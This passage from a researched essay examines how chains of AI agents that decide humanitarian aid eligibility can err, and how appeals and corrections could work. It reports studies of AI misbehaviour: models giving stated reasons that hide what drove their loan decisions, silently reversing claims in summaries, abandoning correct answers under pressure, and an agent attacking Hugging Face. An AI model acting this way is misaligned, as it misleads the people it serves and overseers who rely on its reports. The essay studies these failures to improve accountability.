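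The exact rates would differ in an aid programme. The agents that wrote the reports ran on small, inexpensive models, and a stronger model caught 87.0 percent of the errors in the researcher agent's output. But omissions like the one in Mariam's summary may be harder to catch than these results suggest, because a missing sentence, unlike a false number, leaves nothing on the page to question.

### Which step went wrong?

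Scoring the final answer cannot reveal where in a chain an error arose, as *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) points out. Someone has to go back through the log. Computer scientists call this failure attribution, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned it into a standard test. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer difficult research questions. Three experts marked the decisive error in each one, defined as:

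decisive error = the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to AI models and asked them to find that step and the agent responsible for it.

Later researchers have improved on their results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected another 220 failures, with logs of what each agent received as well as what it produced. Two papers followed in October. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had a model trace how errors spread from step to step before assigning blame. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models without any special method.

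| Best results | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs, without re-running the system | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, short logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, long logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

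The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, so one log changes the score by more than three percentage points. Chen and colleagues used different failures, so their row is only roughly comparable with the others. Models have still improved quickly since 2025, but even the best miss the exact step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

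Mariam's case is like a short log, with only six steps. A real intake agent might take a dozen steps by itself, asking questions, translating answers and looking things up. Liao and colleagues explain that the source of an error is easy to miss because an agent that only passes the error on can look as responsible for it as the agent that introduced it. In Mariam's file, the fraud flag would probably attract the most attention, although the fraud agent only repeated what it had received.

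An appeal is also harder than some of these tests, because the correct answer is what is in dispute. Chen and colleagues' figures come from models that were given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy fell to 59.1 percent in identifying the agent and 26.1 percent in identifying the step.

People find the task hard too. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that agreement among human annotators is often low.

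Researchers disagree about which agent to blame. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the intake agent is responsible for the decision to refuse Mariam because its mistake came earliest. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, so they would blame the matching agent if its instructions told it to verify the summary. When different organisations run the two agents, each could cite a respectable definition under which the other's agent is at fault.

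A reviewer could correct Mariam's case without knowing which agent had failed, by asking about her husband and accepting her answer. But the agency would still need to find the faulty step to know how many other families' summaries are missing sentences.

### When the applicant never sees the summary

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, already runs part of such a chain. One AI tool summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews and another answers questions about policy on the claimant's country, but a caseworker decides the claim. The summarising tool does much the same work as Mariam's intake agent, although asylum decisions don't share out a scarce benefit.

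The digital rights charity Open Rights Group investigated both tools for six months, using ministers' answers to members of parliament and freedom of information requests. Its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when AI has summarised their case. From April to July 2026, after all asylum caseworkers had received the summarising tool, Home Office experts checked 0.3 percent of the summaries it produced. In the earlier pilot, 9 percent of summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that the Home Office removed them.

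The failure rate since then may be higher. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. If that rate held for all summaries, about 220 in every 1,000 would fail, and the experts would look at three. But the Home Office has not published its marking form or sampling results, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were or whether the 203 were typical.

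Illingworth also points out that claimants can correct the transcript of their interview but cannot see the summary. A claimant could therefore correct every error in the transcript and still receive a decision based on a summary that leaves something out. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the AI tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The immigration law service EIN reported that, in the ministry's pilot, AI summaries of transcripts saved an average of 23 minutes per case with no apparent effect on decision quality. A caseworker who doubts a summary can open the transcript. But the summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each point came from, and rereading the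 whole transcript uses up much of the time saved. An omission also gives the caseworker no reason to doubt the summary.

A summary can change what someone said as well as leave things out. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which the models accepted in one version and rejected in the other. Every model reported the rejected claims faithfully less often than the accepted ones, by 4 to 32 percentage points when the prompt simply asked for a summary. Some models refused or added a visible correction, but others reversed the claim without any sign of the change.

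Many of the rejected claims were false or offensive, such as health misinformation, so a plain statement that a husband lost his job would probably be summarised accurately. An asylum seeker's true story can sound implausible, so it may be more likely to be altered. When Zahraei and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before summarising, its most common failure was to change the claim without mentioning in that reasoning whether the claim was true. Open Rights Group says that both Home Office tools use GPT-4o.

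### Reasons that did not drive the decision

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. An agent that writes out its reasoning may therefore only seem to offer the explanation that a proxy means test cannot.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. The researchers changed one trait in an application, left everything else the same, and compared the decisions and the stated reasons. In one test, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the decision, the model gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of its responses.

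In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4 instead explained both decisions by the applicant's debts, which were identical. It treated the debts as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one application, but decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them when it approved the other. An applicant who received the rejection would try to reduce or explain those debts, and would have no reason to mention religion.

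The hidden effects were small, mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. The models' explanations mentioned many of the other traits that influenced their decisions, so stated reasons are often informative. But small effects matter most for people near a cut-off, who also have the most to gain from an appeal. In a chain, the notice may reflect the real reason even less, because the agent that writes it had no part in the decision and can only give a plausible explanation for the result it received.

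### Software that changes before the appeal

South Africans wait up to three months for the result of a grant appeal, and by then the chain of AI agents may no longer work as it did on the day of the decision. Coppi found that AI mostly enters aid agencies through updates and add-ons to products they already use, so an agency may never have decided to adopt it. In some cloud systems, AI features are several layers away from anything staff can see.

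Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes a US nonprofit whose chatbot began giving vulnerable people misleading and even harmful answers after a product update switched on AI features. A similar update to an intake agent could change which facts reach the summary. If the supplier had replaced the model since Mariam's interview, a reviewer who ran the interview again might get a good summary and conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

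Even the same model can give a different answer when it is run again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Gemma misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Someone who ran it only once would have had about a 13 percent chance of missing the error. A rarer error would be much easier to miss. If the intake agent dropped the sentence about Mariam's husband in one run out of 50, a single new run would almost certainly include it.

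### Nobody has the whole file

Several organisations might each run part of Mariam's chain. A charity could interview her, a government office could match the records, a UN agency could score and rank the households, and a software company could look for fraud. Each would have a log of its own part. The UN agency would know that it had received a confirmed income figure, but not what Mariam said in the interview.

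When Chen and colleagues hid what each agent had received, along with information about the system's design, the share of faulty steps that a model could find fell from 30 to 17 percent, and the share of responsible agents it could identify fell from 66 to 54 percent. They also judged that at least 21 percent of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' logs, which contain only what the agents produced, could not be reliably traced. An organisation that keeps its own records but can't see its partners' would have similar gaps.

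Suppliers may also refuse to explain how their AI systems work. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that AI developers in the United States don't have to explain their products, and that many call the information proprietary. This secrecy can contribute to people going months without compensation after a wrongful denial. The EU ruling on trade secrets is unlikely to help a refugee in Dadaab, Kenya.

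### Why agents can be easier to inspect than officials

Human decisions can be even harder to reconstruct. An official who interviews 40 families in a day may leave only a tick on a form for each and remember none of the families by the time of an appeal. Officials may also give reasons other than the ones they acted on, as may have happened when Telangana refused Bismillah Bee a second time.

Software can keep a full decision record. In its *Architectural Framework for Agentic AI in Identity & Eligibility*, Microsoft promises that its agents log all processes, though this is a seller's description of a design. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for US state and local agencies, includes an accessible audit trail among its four principles. Chen and colleagues' figures support that advice, since models found many more of the faulty steps when they had complete logs.

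Researchers can also run experiments on agents that they could not run on a human official. Arcuschin and colleagues discovered that religion affected a model's loan decisions by giving it thousands of applications twice, with one detail changed. A human loan officer would soon notice the repetition.

Such experiments are becoming affordable. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI investigator look for the causes of odd behaviour by changing parts of a prompt and running the model again. When the investigator gave the variables in the code neutral names, Gemma's error fell from 26 runs in 30 to one. Tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of what a change would do. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2 in computing fees. This excludes staff time, but it is small compared with the cost of months of rations.

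In Mariam's case, an investigator could add the missing sentence to the summary, run the later agents again and see whether she would have qualified. The result would be much stronger evidence than the notice or any agent's account of its own reasons. The investigator would need the original models and access to every organisation's part of the chain, which Mariam could not get. They would also need a recording or full transcript of the interview, because the other five agents' logs could not contain a sentence that the intake agent never passed on.

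## How could a chain of AI agents correct a wrong decision?

Mariam can get aid again only if someone finds the sentence that the intake agent left out and undoes what the other agents did because it was missing. Few designers of AI agents have planned for this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined published agent designs and found that many could retry a failed task, but only two clearly described how to undo an agent's actions. Retrying would not help Mariam, because if the notice agent ran again on the same file, it would send her a second wrong letter. The paper found one clear provision for challenging a decision, and it came from general research on contestable AI, not a working agent.

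Her appeal is therefore hypothetical, although engineers have proposed many of the parts it would need. Suppose she had been receiving $40 a month and the interview was for a renewal. The charity, the government office, the software company and the UN agency each run part of the chain, and the UN agency also sends the notices and makes the payments.

### One case number and one body that answers

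Mariam's notice should carry one case number and name one body that is responsible for the whole chain. The UN agency is the natural choice because it controls the list and the payments. Otherwise, the charity could truthfully tell her that it doesn't decide who gets aid, and the UN agency could reply that it only used the income figure it was given. Her appeal would then depend on the kind of referral that rarely got results in Somalia.

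The agency must be able to trace the case number to the exact run of each agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a similar problem after an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see what the agent had done to its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the test that had produced the attack. The paper calls for a protocol that would let the target of such an attack report what it saw, so that the AI supplier could trace the report to the run responsible. Aid agencies should find this easier because the partners know each other and can agree on a shared case number in advance.

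Each run also needs a link to someone accountable for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding: confirming the identity of a person or organisation and linking them to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The name does not have to be public. The link must identify the particular instance of the agent, because the same model may have interviewed thousands of other people.

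*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes signed credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permissions. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it. Without such credentials, Mariam's file might show that a named caseworker confirmed her husband's income, although the caseworker never saw it. A reviewer would probably trust that entry more than a machine's guess.

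The reviewer also has to know what each agent was allowed to do. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's powers against the same versioned record that sets out what an organisation's staff may decide. That record could show whether the fraud agent had the power to block Mariam's payment or only to flag it. It should also list the reviewer's power to reinstate her, or the payment system might reject the reviewer's instruction.

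This works only if the partners agree to it before the chain starts running. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents run by one organisation from agents that several organisations run under shared rules. In the second arrangement, no single organisation can control the whole system. The UN agency can answer for the chain only if its partners have promised to hand over their logs and make corrections by a fixed date.

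### Aid while the appeal is open

If payments stop during the appeal, Mariam's family goes without the money until the agencies decide, whereas if payments continue, the agency pays for any delay and has a reason to work faster. The US Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts them off. The Court accepted that some people would receive money they were not entitled to, and that the state would probably never get it back.

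Americans who appeal promptly against a cut to their food assistance can generally keep getting the old amount until their hearing is decided, though they have to repay the extra if they lose. This protection ends with their current approval period, so it would not help someone refused at renewal, as Mariam was. An aid agency that reassesses everyone each year would need a rule that covers renewals too.

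First-time applicants have no payment to continue. The agency could decide their appeals first, or make a small interim payment to those who seem to have a strong case.

The payment system needs a hold that keeps Mariam's payments going and that the agents cannot overwrite. Otherwise, the ranking agent would drop her again when it produced the next list. The fraud agent must also ignore the fact that she appealed, or complaining could make her look more suspicious.

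### Correcting the fact and running the chain again

The reviewer first needs the interview recording, what each agent received and produced, and the software versions, rules and list in use that day. *Pollard* (2026) describes a system that records the actions it refuses as well as those it carries out. The reviewer could learn from such a record that the matching agent had tried to look for later transfers but lacked permission.

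Pollard does not record whether the evidence supports a claim. To help reviewers check this, *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests attaching to each claim a pointer to the passage it came from. A reviewer checking "Sends money home" could then go straight to that part of the transcript, where the next sentence might be about the lost job. The reviewer still has to read past the highlighted words, because the pointers cover only what the summary includes.

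The reviewer would then ask Mariam about the job and look for support, such as a call to her husband or the lack of transfers since February. If her account holds up, the reviewer adds the missing fact, keeps the old summary for the record, and runs the later agents again. The results might look like this:

| Agent | Original result | Result with the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Record matching | Income confirmed | Transfers stopped in February |
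| Scoring | 46 out of 100 | 71 out of 100 |
| Ranking | 1,310th | 412th |
| Fraud detection | Possible concealment | No flag |
| Notice | Refusal | Draft approval, held for the reviewer |

The agents should run in a copy of the system that cannot send letters or move money. The ranking agent should put Mariam into the original list rather than today's, so that people who applied after her don't push her out.

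Because an agent's answers can vary, the reviewer could run the chain 20 times with the missing fact and 20 times without it. If the chain refuses her once with the fact and 19 times without it, the omission very likely caused the refusal. If it refuses her about half the time either way, the chain is unreliable for her case, and the original refusal deserves little weight. If the supplier has withdrawn the original model, the reviewer can still decide the case on the facts.

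The reviewer should treat the re-run as evidence and not let it decide the appeal. Suppose the scoring agent still gives Mariam 46 after the correction, although the programme's rules clearly put a family with no income near the top. The reviewer should be able to reinstate her anyway and report the fault. If the re-run were final, Mariam would be in the same position as the South Africans whose appeals only repeat the original check.

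### Carrying the correction to every copy

By the time Mariam wins her case, the error about her income may be in the charity's notes, the government's matched records, the UN agency's scores and the software company's list of suspicious cases. If the UN agency corrects only its own file, the next overnight update from a partner could bring the error back.

The UN agency therefore needs to know which entries came from which. Pollard builds on research into provenance, which records how one piece of data derives from another. If the confirmed income links to the summary, and the fraud flag links to the confirmed income, software can follow the links and list every entry that relied on the omission. The agency can then send each partner a correction, require confirmation, and mark the old version so no update can restore it. European data protection law already requires organisations to pass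 corrections on to those they gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Engineers have worked more on the related problem of withdrawing an agent's permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this problem largely unsolved when agents have passed their permissions on to other agents. It describes standards that let organisations alert each other almost immediately when they withdraw access. Agencies could probably send data corrections the same way, though a partner that ignored the alert would still have the wrong data.

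A correction should not remove conclusions that other evidence still supports. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains. A similar rule could work for fraud flags. The flag on Mariam's file should disappear because it is based only on the wrong income. If the software company had also found a second registration with her fingerprints, someone would still need to investigate it.

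Mariam's payments continued during the appeal, so the agency owes her nothing for that period. A new applicant who won after two months would be owed $80. The agency should label the money as back payment, or the matching agent might count the deposit as income and cause another refusal. Chan and colleagues point out that some harm cannot be undone and may call for compensation. For example, if the applicant's family took out a loan to buy food, the $80 doesn't cover the interest.

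Chan and colleagues also warn that easy reversals can make developers and users less careful. The partners could reduce this risk by charging each correction to the organisation whose agent made the error, but they often can't trace the fault reliably. Agreeing in advance on a fixed split of the cost would at least keep families from waiting while the partners argue over blame.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that remedies should fix the rules as well as individual outcomes. If the intake agent tends to drop sentences about lost jobs, reinstating Mariam won't stop it from doing so in the next interview.

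### Who should hear the appeal?

The cheapest way to review a decision would be to ask the same system to reconsider it. The system could correct an error if given new or previously missing data, but it would probably overlook the same details as before.

A separate model may make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The agency should therefore test a second model on cases with known errors before relying on it.

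An AI reviewer might also change its decision under pressure. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions and then challenged their answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17 percent. Newer models may change their answers less often. But if an AI reviewer yields to whoever insists most, it will favour confident applicants over frightened ones. An agency could test for this by submitting timid and forceful versions of the same case and comparing the results.

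Human officials also make poor safeguards when they only check a machine's work. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green warned that this kind of oversight can make a faulty system look safe, and argued that agencies should first have to show that the oversight works. People don't always defer to the machine, but their own judgement can make the results less accurate. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw a computer's risk score for criminal defendants made worse predictions than the score alone.

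Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Officials may still follow advice from either source too readily. Michigan's experience is consistent with this, since involving staff did not make the state's fraud findings reliable.

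The reviewer's working conditions probably matter as much as whether the reviewer is a person or a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling overseers clearly that they may override the system and training them on cases known to be wrong. It also recommends that, where managers measure how many cases staff get through, overriding the system should not harm their careers. An official with a target of 40 appeals a day would have about 12 minutes for Mariam's, which might not be enough to listen to her interview.

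A community panel could know things that aren't in any file. Mariam's neighbours, for example, may well have heard that her husband lost his job. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of choosing aid recipients in 640 Indonesian villages. Community meetings were slightly worse than a proxy means test at identifying households with low spending, but villagers were more satisfied with the results. The study did not cover appeals, where panel members would hear private details about people they know. In a camp where residents fear the committee, a panel would discourage people from appealing.

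The best reviewer for Mariam's case is probably an official from outside the team that built the list, with access to the recording and the power to order payment. A second model could help by comparing the transcript with the summary and listing what is missing. Neighbours could give evidence if Mariam agreed, but they would not decide the case. Even if an AI reviewer became more accurate than the official, Abiri's argument would still be a reason to use a person in some cases, because accuracy alone does not persuade people that a decision was made rightfully. But a family that needs food may prefer a correct answer today to a hearing next month, so software could approve clear cases at once and leave the rest to people.

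### Can software queue people without rejecting them?

One proposed safeguard is to limit what the software may do. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own." A person decides who gets aid, can veto the software's suggestions, and can be asked for reasons. Under this rule, the fraud agent could have referred Mariam's case to an official but could not have stopped her payment.

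One of AllotNet's two main parts learns how people weigh seven ethical criteria when they choose whom to help, and the other plans how to spend a budget. Nowak trained the first part on about 93 million simulated choices. The model passed all 16 planned checks, such as recovering the order of importance that Nowak had set for the criteria. But the checks were easier to pass because the simulated people weighed the criteria in the same mathematical form that the model assumes. Nowak has not trained the model on any real judgements. The only real responses so far came from 12 people who tried out the survey before its launch, and Nowak excluded their answers.

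In the planner's test, households left in the queue got no aid even though the software never formally rejected them. Nowak gave the planner $12 million and 400,000 invented households, 272,508 of which could not cover their basic needs. It chose 109,650 of these for aid, leaving about 163,000 with nothing.

The queue also didn't put the neediest households first. Only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores received a plan, because the planner prioritized improvement per dollar and larger families cost more to help. One household ranked 281st for need lacked 97 percent of what it required and got nothing, while another ranked 221,544th lacked less than 6 percent and got about $6 a month. Nowak acknowledges this and writes that whoever reviews the queue needs to know it does not rank households by need.

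Whether a low place in a queue amounts to rejection depends on whether the money will reach it. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model programmes that rank groups of people and pay from the top. Everyone above the cut-off group receives help and everyone below it has no chance. Members of the cut-off group share what is left:

chance of receiving aid = places left ÷ people in the cut-off group

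If 20 places remain for a group of 50, each person has a 40 percent chance of getting one. Mariam was 1,310th when there was money for 1,000 people, so her chance was zero.

An official who works down the list until the money runs out will never open her file. In one respect this is worse than a refusal, because she has no decision to appeal. Nowak's rule would protect her better with a deadline. If a household has received no aid by a set date, the agency would have to treat this as a refusal, give reasons and allow an appeal. The agency would not need to review all 163,000 files before the deadline, but anyone in the queue could ask a person to look at theirs.

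### A reserve for successful appeals

To reinstate Mariam without taking another family's place, the agency can set money aside for appeals at the start.

Suppose the programme has $480,000 for a year, enough to pay 1,000 households $40 a month. One hundred households appeal at the start of the year, and the reviewers take two months to decide. Sixty of the 100 received aid the year before, so their payments continue during the review. Thirty appeals succeed, including 15 from these 60 households.

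The 30 winners are each owed 12 payments, or 360 in total. The 45 earlier recipients who lose have each received two payments, or 90 in total. The appeals therefore cost 450 payments, or $18,000, which is a little under 4 percent of the budget. The agency could plan for this in three ways:

| | Households on the first list | Monthly payment | What happens after the appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1,000 | $40 | 45 families lose their last ten months of aid, or everyone's payment falls to about $38.25 |
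| Fewer places | 960 | $40 | Nobody loses aid, and three more families join for ten months |
| Smaller payments | 1,000 | $38.40 | Nobody loses a place, and $1,920 is left over |

Cutting the first list to 960 leaves out 40 families who would otherwise have started the year with aid. This is less unfair than it looks, because some of them were on the list only because of mistakes about other families. If all 30 families who win their appeals rank above the last 30 on the original list, a correct list would have left those last 30 out. Still, a cut of $1.60 a month seems easier to bear than losing a place, though that may not be true where rations are already too small to live on.

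The agency has to guess the size of the reserve in advance. It could start with the number of successful appeals in the previous year, but should expect more if it makes appealing easier. The reserve must not cap the number of appeals that succeed. If 50 families prove their cases and the money covers only 40, the other 10 still have a right to their places under the programme's rules, and the agency has to find the money elsewhere. Managers who can spend whatever is left in the reserve have a reason to turn appeals down, so someone else should decide when to release the money.

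### Cost, delay and fraud

Paying people during an appeal costs money when they lose, and some may appeal only to gain another two months of aid. Stopping their payments harms the people who go on to win. A simple comparison shows when it is better to continue:

share who win × harm of missing $1 > share who lose × harm of wrongly paying $1

In the example, 15 of the 60 people with continued payments win their appeals and 45 lose. Continuing payments is worthwhile if missing a dollar harms an eligible family at least three times as much as the programme is harmed by paying a dollar to a family that doesn't qualify. This seems likely in a camp like Kakuma, where most refugee households depend entirely on aid. If only 1 percent of appeals succeeded, the harm to the eligible family would have to be at least 99 times the harm to the programme. But a low success rate would justify stopping payments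 only if outsiders had checked a sample of the rejected appeals.

Agencies can limit abuse without stopping payments to everyone who appeals. They could allow one appeal per decision, set a short deadline for deciding it, and stop payments early only when a human has confirmed strong evidence of fraud, such as the same fingerprints under two names. Making people who lose repay the money, as the American food programme does, would discourage weak appeals, but it would also deter honest people who are unsure of winning. Collecting $80 from a destitute family could also cost more than $80.

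Reviewing the appeals need not be expensive. If each one takes an hour and a half and a reviewer costs $20 an hour, 100 appeals cost $3,000 to review. Those appeals redirect $14,400 to the 30 families who should have received it. Shorter reviews would save money but might miss a decisive sentence in an appeal.

The technical work could cost more, particularly for a small charity. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other organisations recognise them, whereas tools for stopping an agent or undoing its actions help even if few others adopt them. A charity could therefore begin with what it controls, by keeping the interview recordings, printing a case number on every notice, and saving a dated copy of each summary it passes on. That would preserve the sentence missing from Mariam's file, even if the partners took years to connect their systems.

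## How can errors be corrected for people who never complain?

Mariam got her aid back because she appealed. If the intake agent omitted a similar sentence from a hundred other interviews, most of those families would probably not complain, because they were afraid or could not understand the notice. Agencies can make it easier for these families to complain, let someone else complain for them, or look for errors without waiting for a complaint.

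### Chat tools that answer questions

Annan (2026), who heads research and innovation at the IRC, writes in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that Signpost, an information service led by the charity, has reached 20 million people. Nearly 591,000 of them, about 3 percent, received one-to-one guidance from moderators, but neither figure measures how many decisions changed.

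The IRC tested an AI assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before using it with the people who use Signpost. Moderators and protection officers judged whether its answers were safe, suited to the person asking and sensitive to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52 to 77 percent, and staff reported working about 70 percent faster. Because nearly a quarter of the answers still failed, a person checked every reply, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model.

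A newer version has answered some people directly in Mexico since July 2026. Cisco, which helps fund it, reports in *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) that people in the pilot get a first reply to most questions in under ten seconds, when they used to wait hours or days. The AI agent passes sensitive cases to a caseworker. A mother, a grandmother and a child who had just arrived in Mexico City with nowhere to sleep found a shelter the same day. Nobody had refused them a place, though, and Cisco's account mentions no reversed decisions.

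AI can also sort the messages people send in. In Jordan, UNHCR uses it to transcribe and categorise refugees' voice messages, as Pierluigi, de France and Weiss explain in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*. This lets people who can't write complain in their own words. But sorting messages by topic could hide the appeals among them, as in Doolow.

An agency could have the software flag appeals specifically, but the ones it missed would be hard to find. Suppose 300 of 10,000 messages are appeals and the software misses 30. A staff member who read 200 of the messages it had not flagged would most likely find one missed appeal or none. It would be safer to let callers press a key to ask for a review, regardless of how the software classifies their message.

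Other tools help people prepare their case. The IRC has an early-stage assistant called ALMA that helps refugees and other newcomers to the United States work out which documents they need. American patients can use tools such as Fight Health Insurance to draft an appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. No one seems to have published a test of such a tool on aid appeals. In Bihar, offering to file a complaint worked far better than explaining the law, so a tool that submits an appeal and follows up on it would probably help more than one that only gives advice.

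### Wrong deadlines, lost data and no way past the chatbot

Bad advice can make someone lose their appeal. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, which combines Mozilla projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, asked three AI models 30 questions about asylum in English and Farsi. A bilingual reviewer scored the answers out of 5. All three models scored lower in Farsi. Mistral Small's score fell the most, from 4.10 to 3.55.

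In one question, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days he had to appeal the rejection of his asylum claim. The models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers did not always match. Someone who believes they have 30 days when they have 15 could lose the right to appeal. A safety filter rated one of the answers as factual and fully compliant, although it could not look up the deadline.

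These models are old, and only one person scored the answers. Newer models probably do better, but many of the languages spoken in refugee camps have far less written material for them to learn from than Farsi does. For something as important as a deadline, the tool should copy the date from a list that staff keep current.

A digital complaint also creates data. In *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska report on 12 interviews and two workshops that the language charity CLEAR Global held in February and March 2026. The participants were aid practitioners, so their accounts of affected people are second-hand. One called people's awareness of what happens to their data "almost non-existent". People often agree to share it because they think they will get no aid otherwise. If a woman uses her husband's phone to ask for help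 with his violence, he may be able to read her messages.

In a case from Ukraine, people who applied unsuccessfully for international aid automatically became ineligible for national support. They could not appeal or get their details removed from the international database. Maubert and colleagues also found that the staff who collect data often can't correct it, because they have no access to the central system. CLEAR Global's *How to hold organizations accountable for their use of digital technology* (2026), a guide for people in crises, explains what they have a right to know and how to report a problem. The guide may help them ask better questions, but it can't force an agency to answer them.

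The charity Solidarités International runs a chatbot in Lebanon that gives only answers staff have written and approved. Many users said they preferred it to staff for certain topics. But Pierluigi and colleagues warn that if a chatbot is the only way to make contact, people have to use a machine before anyone will listen to them. They argue that people must be able to reach an aid worker when a request concerns a right, their protection or a sensitive situation. That should include every appeal, and people should not have to convince a chatbot first that they need to speak to a person.

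### Writing down what people say in passing

People often mention a problem to an aid worker at a distribution, and nobody writes it down. From 2017 to 2019, Oxfam gave staff, partners and volunteers in Iraq, Gaza, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen a shared system for recording these remarks, using mobile forms where the authorities allowed them. Oxfam's own evaluation, *Responsive Listening through Improved Feedback Mechanisms* (2019), found that documentation of face-to-face feedback, as reported by staff and partners, rose from 48 to 65 percent.

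The system reached people whom ALNAP's surveys of aid recipients leave out. Forty-three percent of the feedback came from people who were not receiving Oxfam's aid, and most of them were asking for it. More than 80 percent of cases concerned selection criteria, such as someone not being eligible. Oxfam found these especially hard to answer. Staff had to ask the people who designed the programme whether there had been a mistake, and the list of recipients sometimes came from the authorities.

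Most of the resulting changes were operational. The Syrian team changed the soap and shampoo it handed out, and the Yemeni team moved water points. Some changes came closer to allocation decisions. Staff in Iraq used the feedback to check that lists were accurate, and the Gaza team paid for research into new criteria. But the evaluation doesn't report how many people were added to a list because somebody recorded their remark.

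Recording feedback does not help people who never give any. Men gave at least 53 percent of the feedback and women 33 percent, with the rest coming from groups or people whose sex was not recorded. Men reported minor dissatisfaction more than twice as often as women. Only 59 of 2,360 submissions came from aid recipients who identified as having a disability. In Yemen, women often hung up when a man answered the helpline, so Oxfam assigned a female operator.

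### When somebody else complains

Community paralegals have some legal training, though they aren't lawyers, and help people deal with officials. In Kenya, paralegals from the Nubian Rights Forum help members of a minority apply for identity documents that officials have long made hard for them to get. Abdullahi has the opposite problem, since he has to show that he is not a citizen, but someone who knows the registry might help him too.

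Sandefur and Siddiqi (2013) tested this kind of help in Liberia by offering it to randomly chosen people who had a dispute. Within a few months, those offered it were paying fewer bribes and their households had more secure access to food. Their disputes were mostly with relatives, neighbours or local officials, so the results may not apply to disputes with a food agency that is immune from lawsuits.

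Refugee-led groups have other advantages. Their members speak the languages and don't have to get past a gate to meet people. They can also complain on behalf of frightened families without naming them, for instance by telling an agency that twelve households in one block lost their rations after a registration drive. The agency could not reinstate those households from the complaint alone, but it could search its own records for everyone affected by the drive. But groups that depend on the agency for funding may be reluctant to press it, and group leaders may favour their own relatives or ethnic group.

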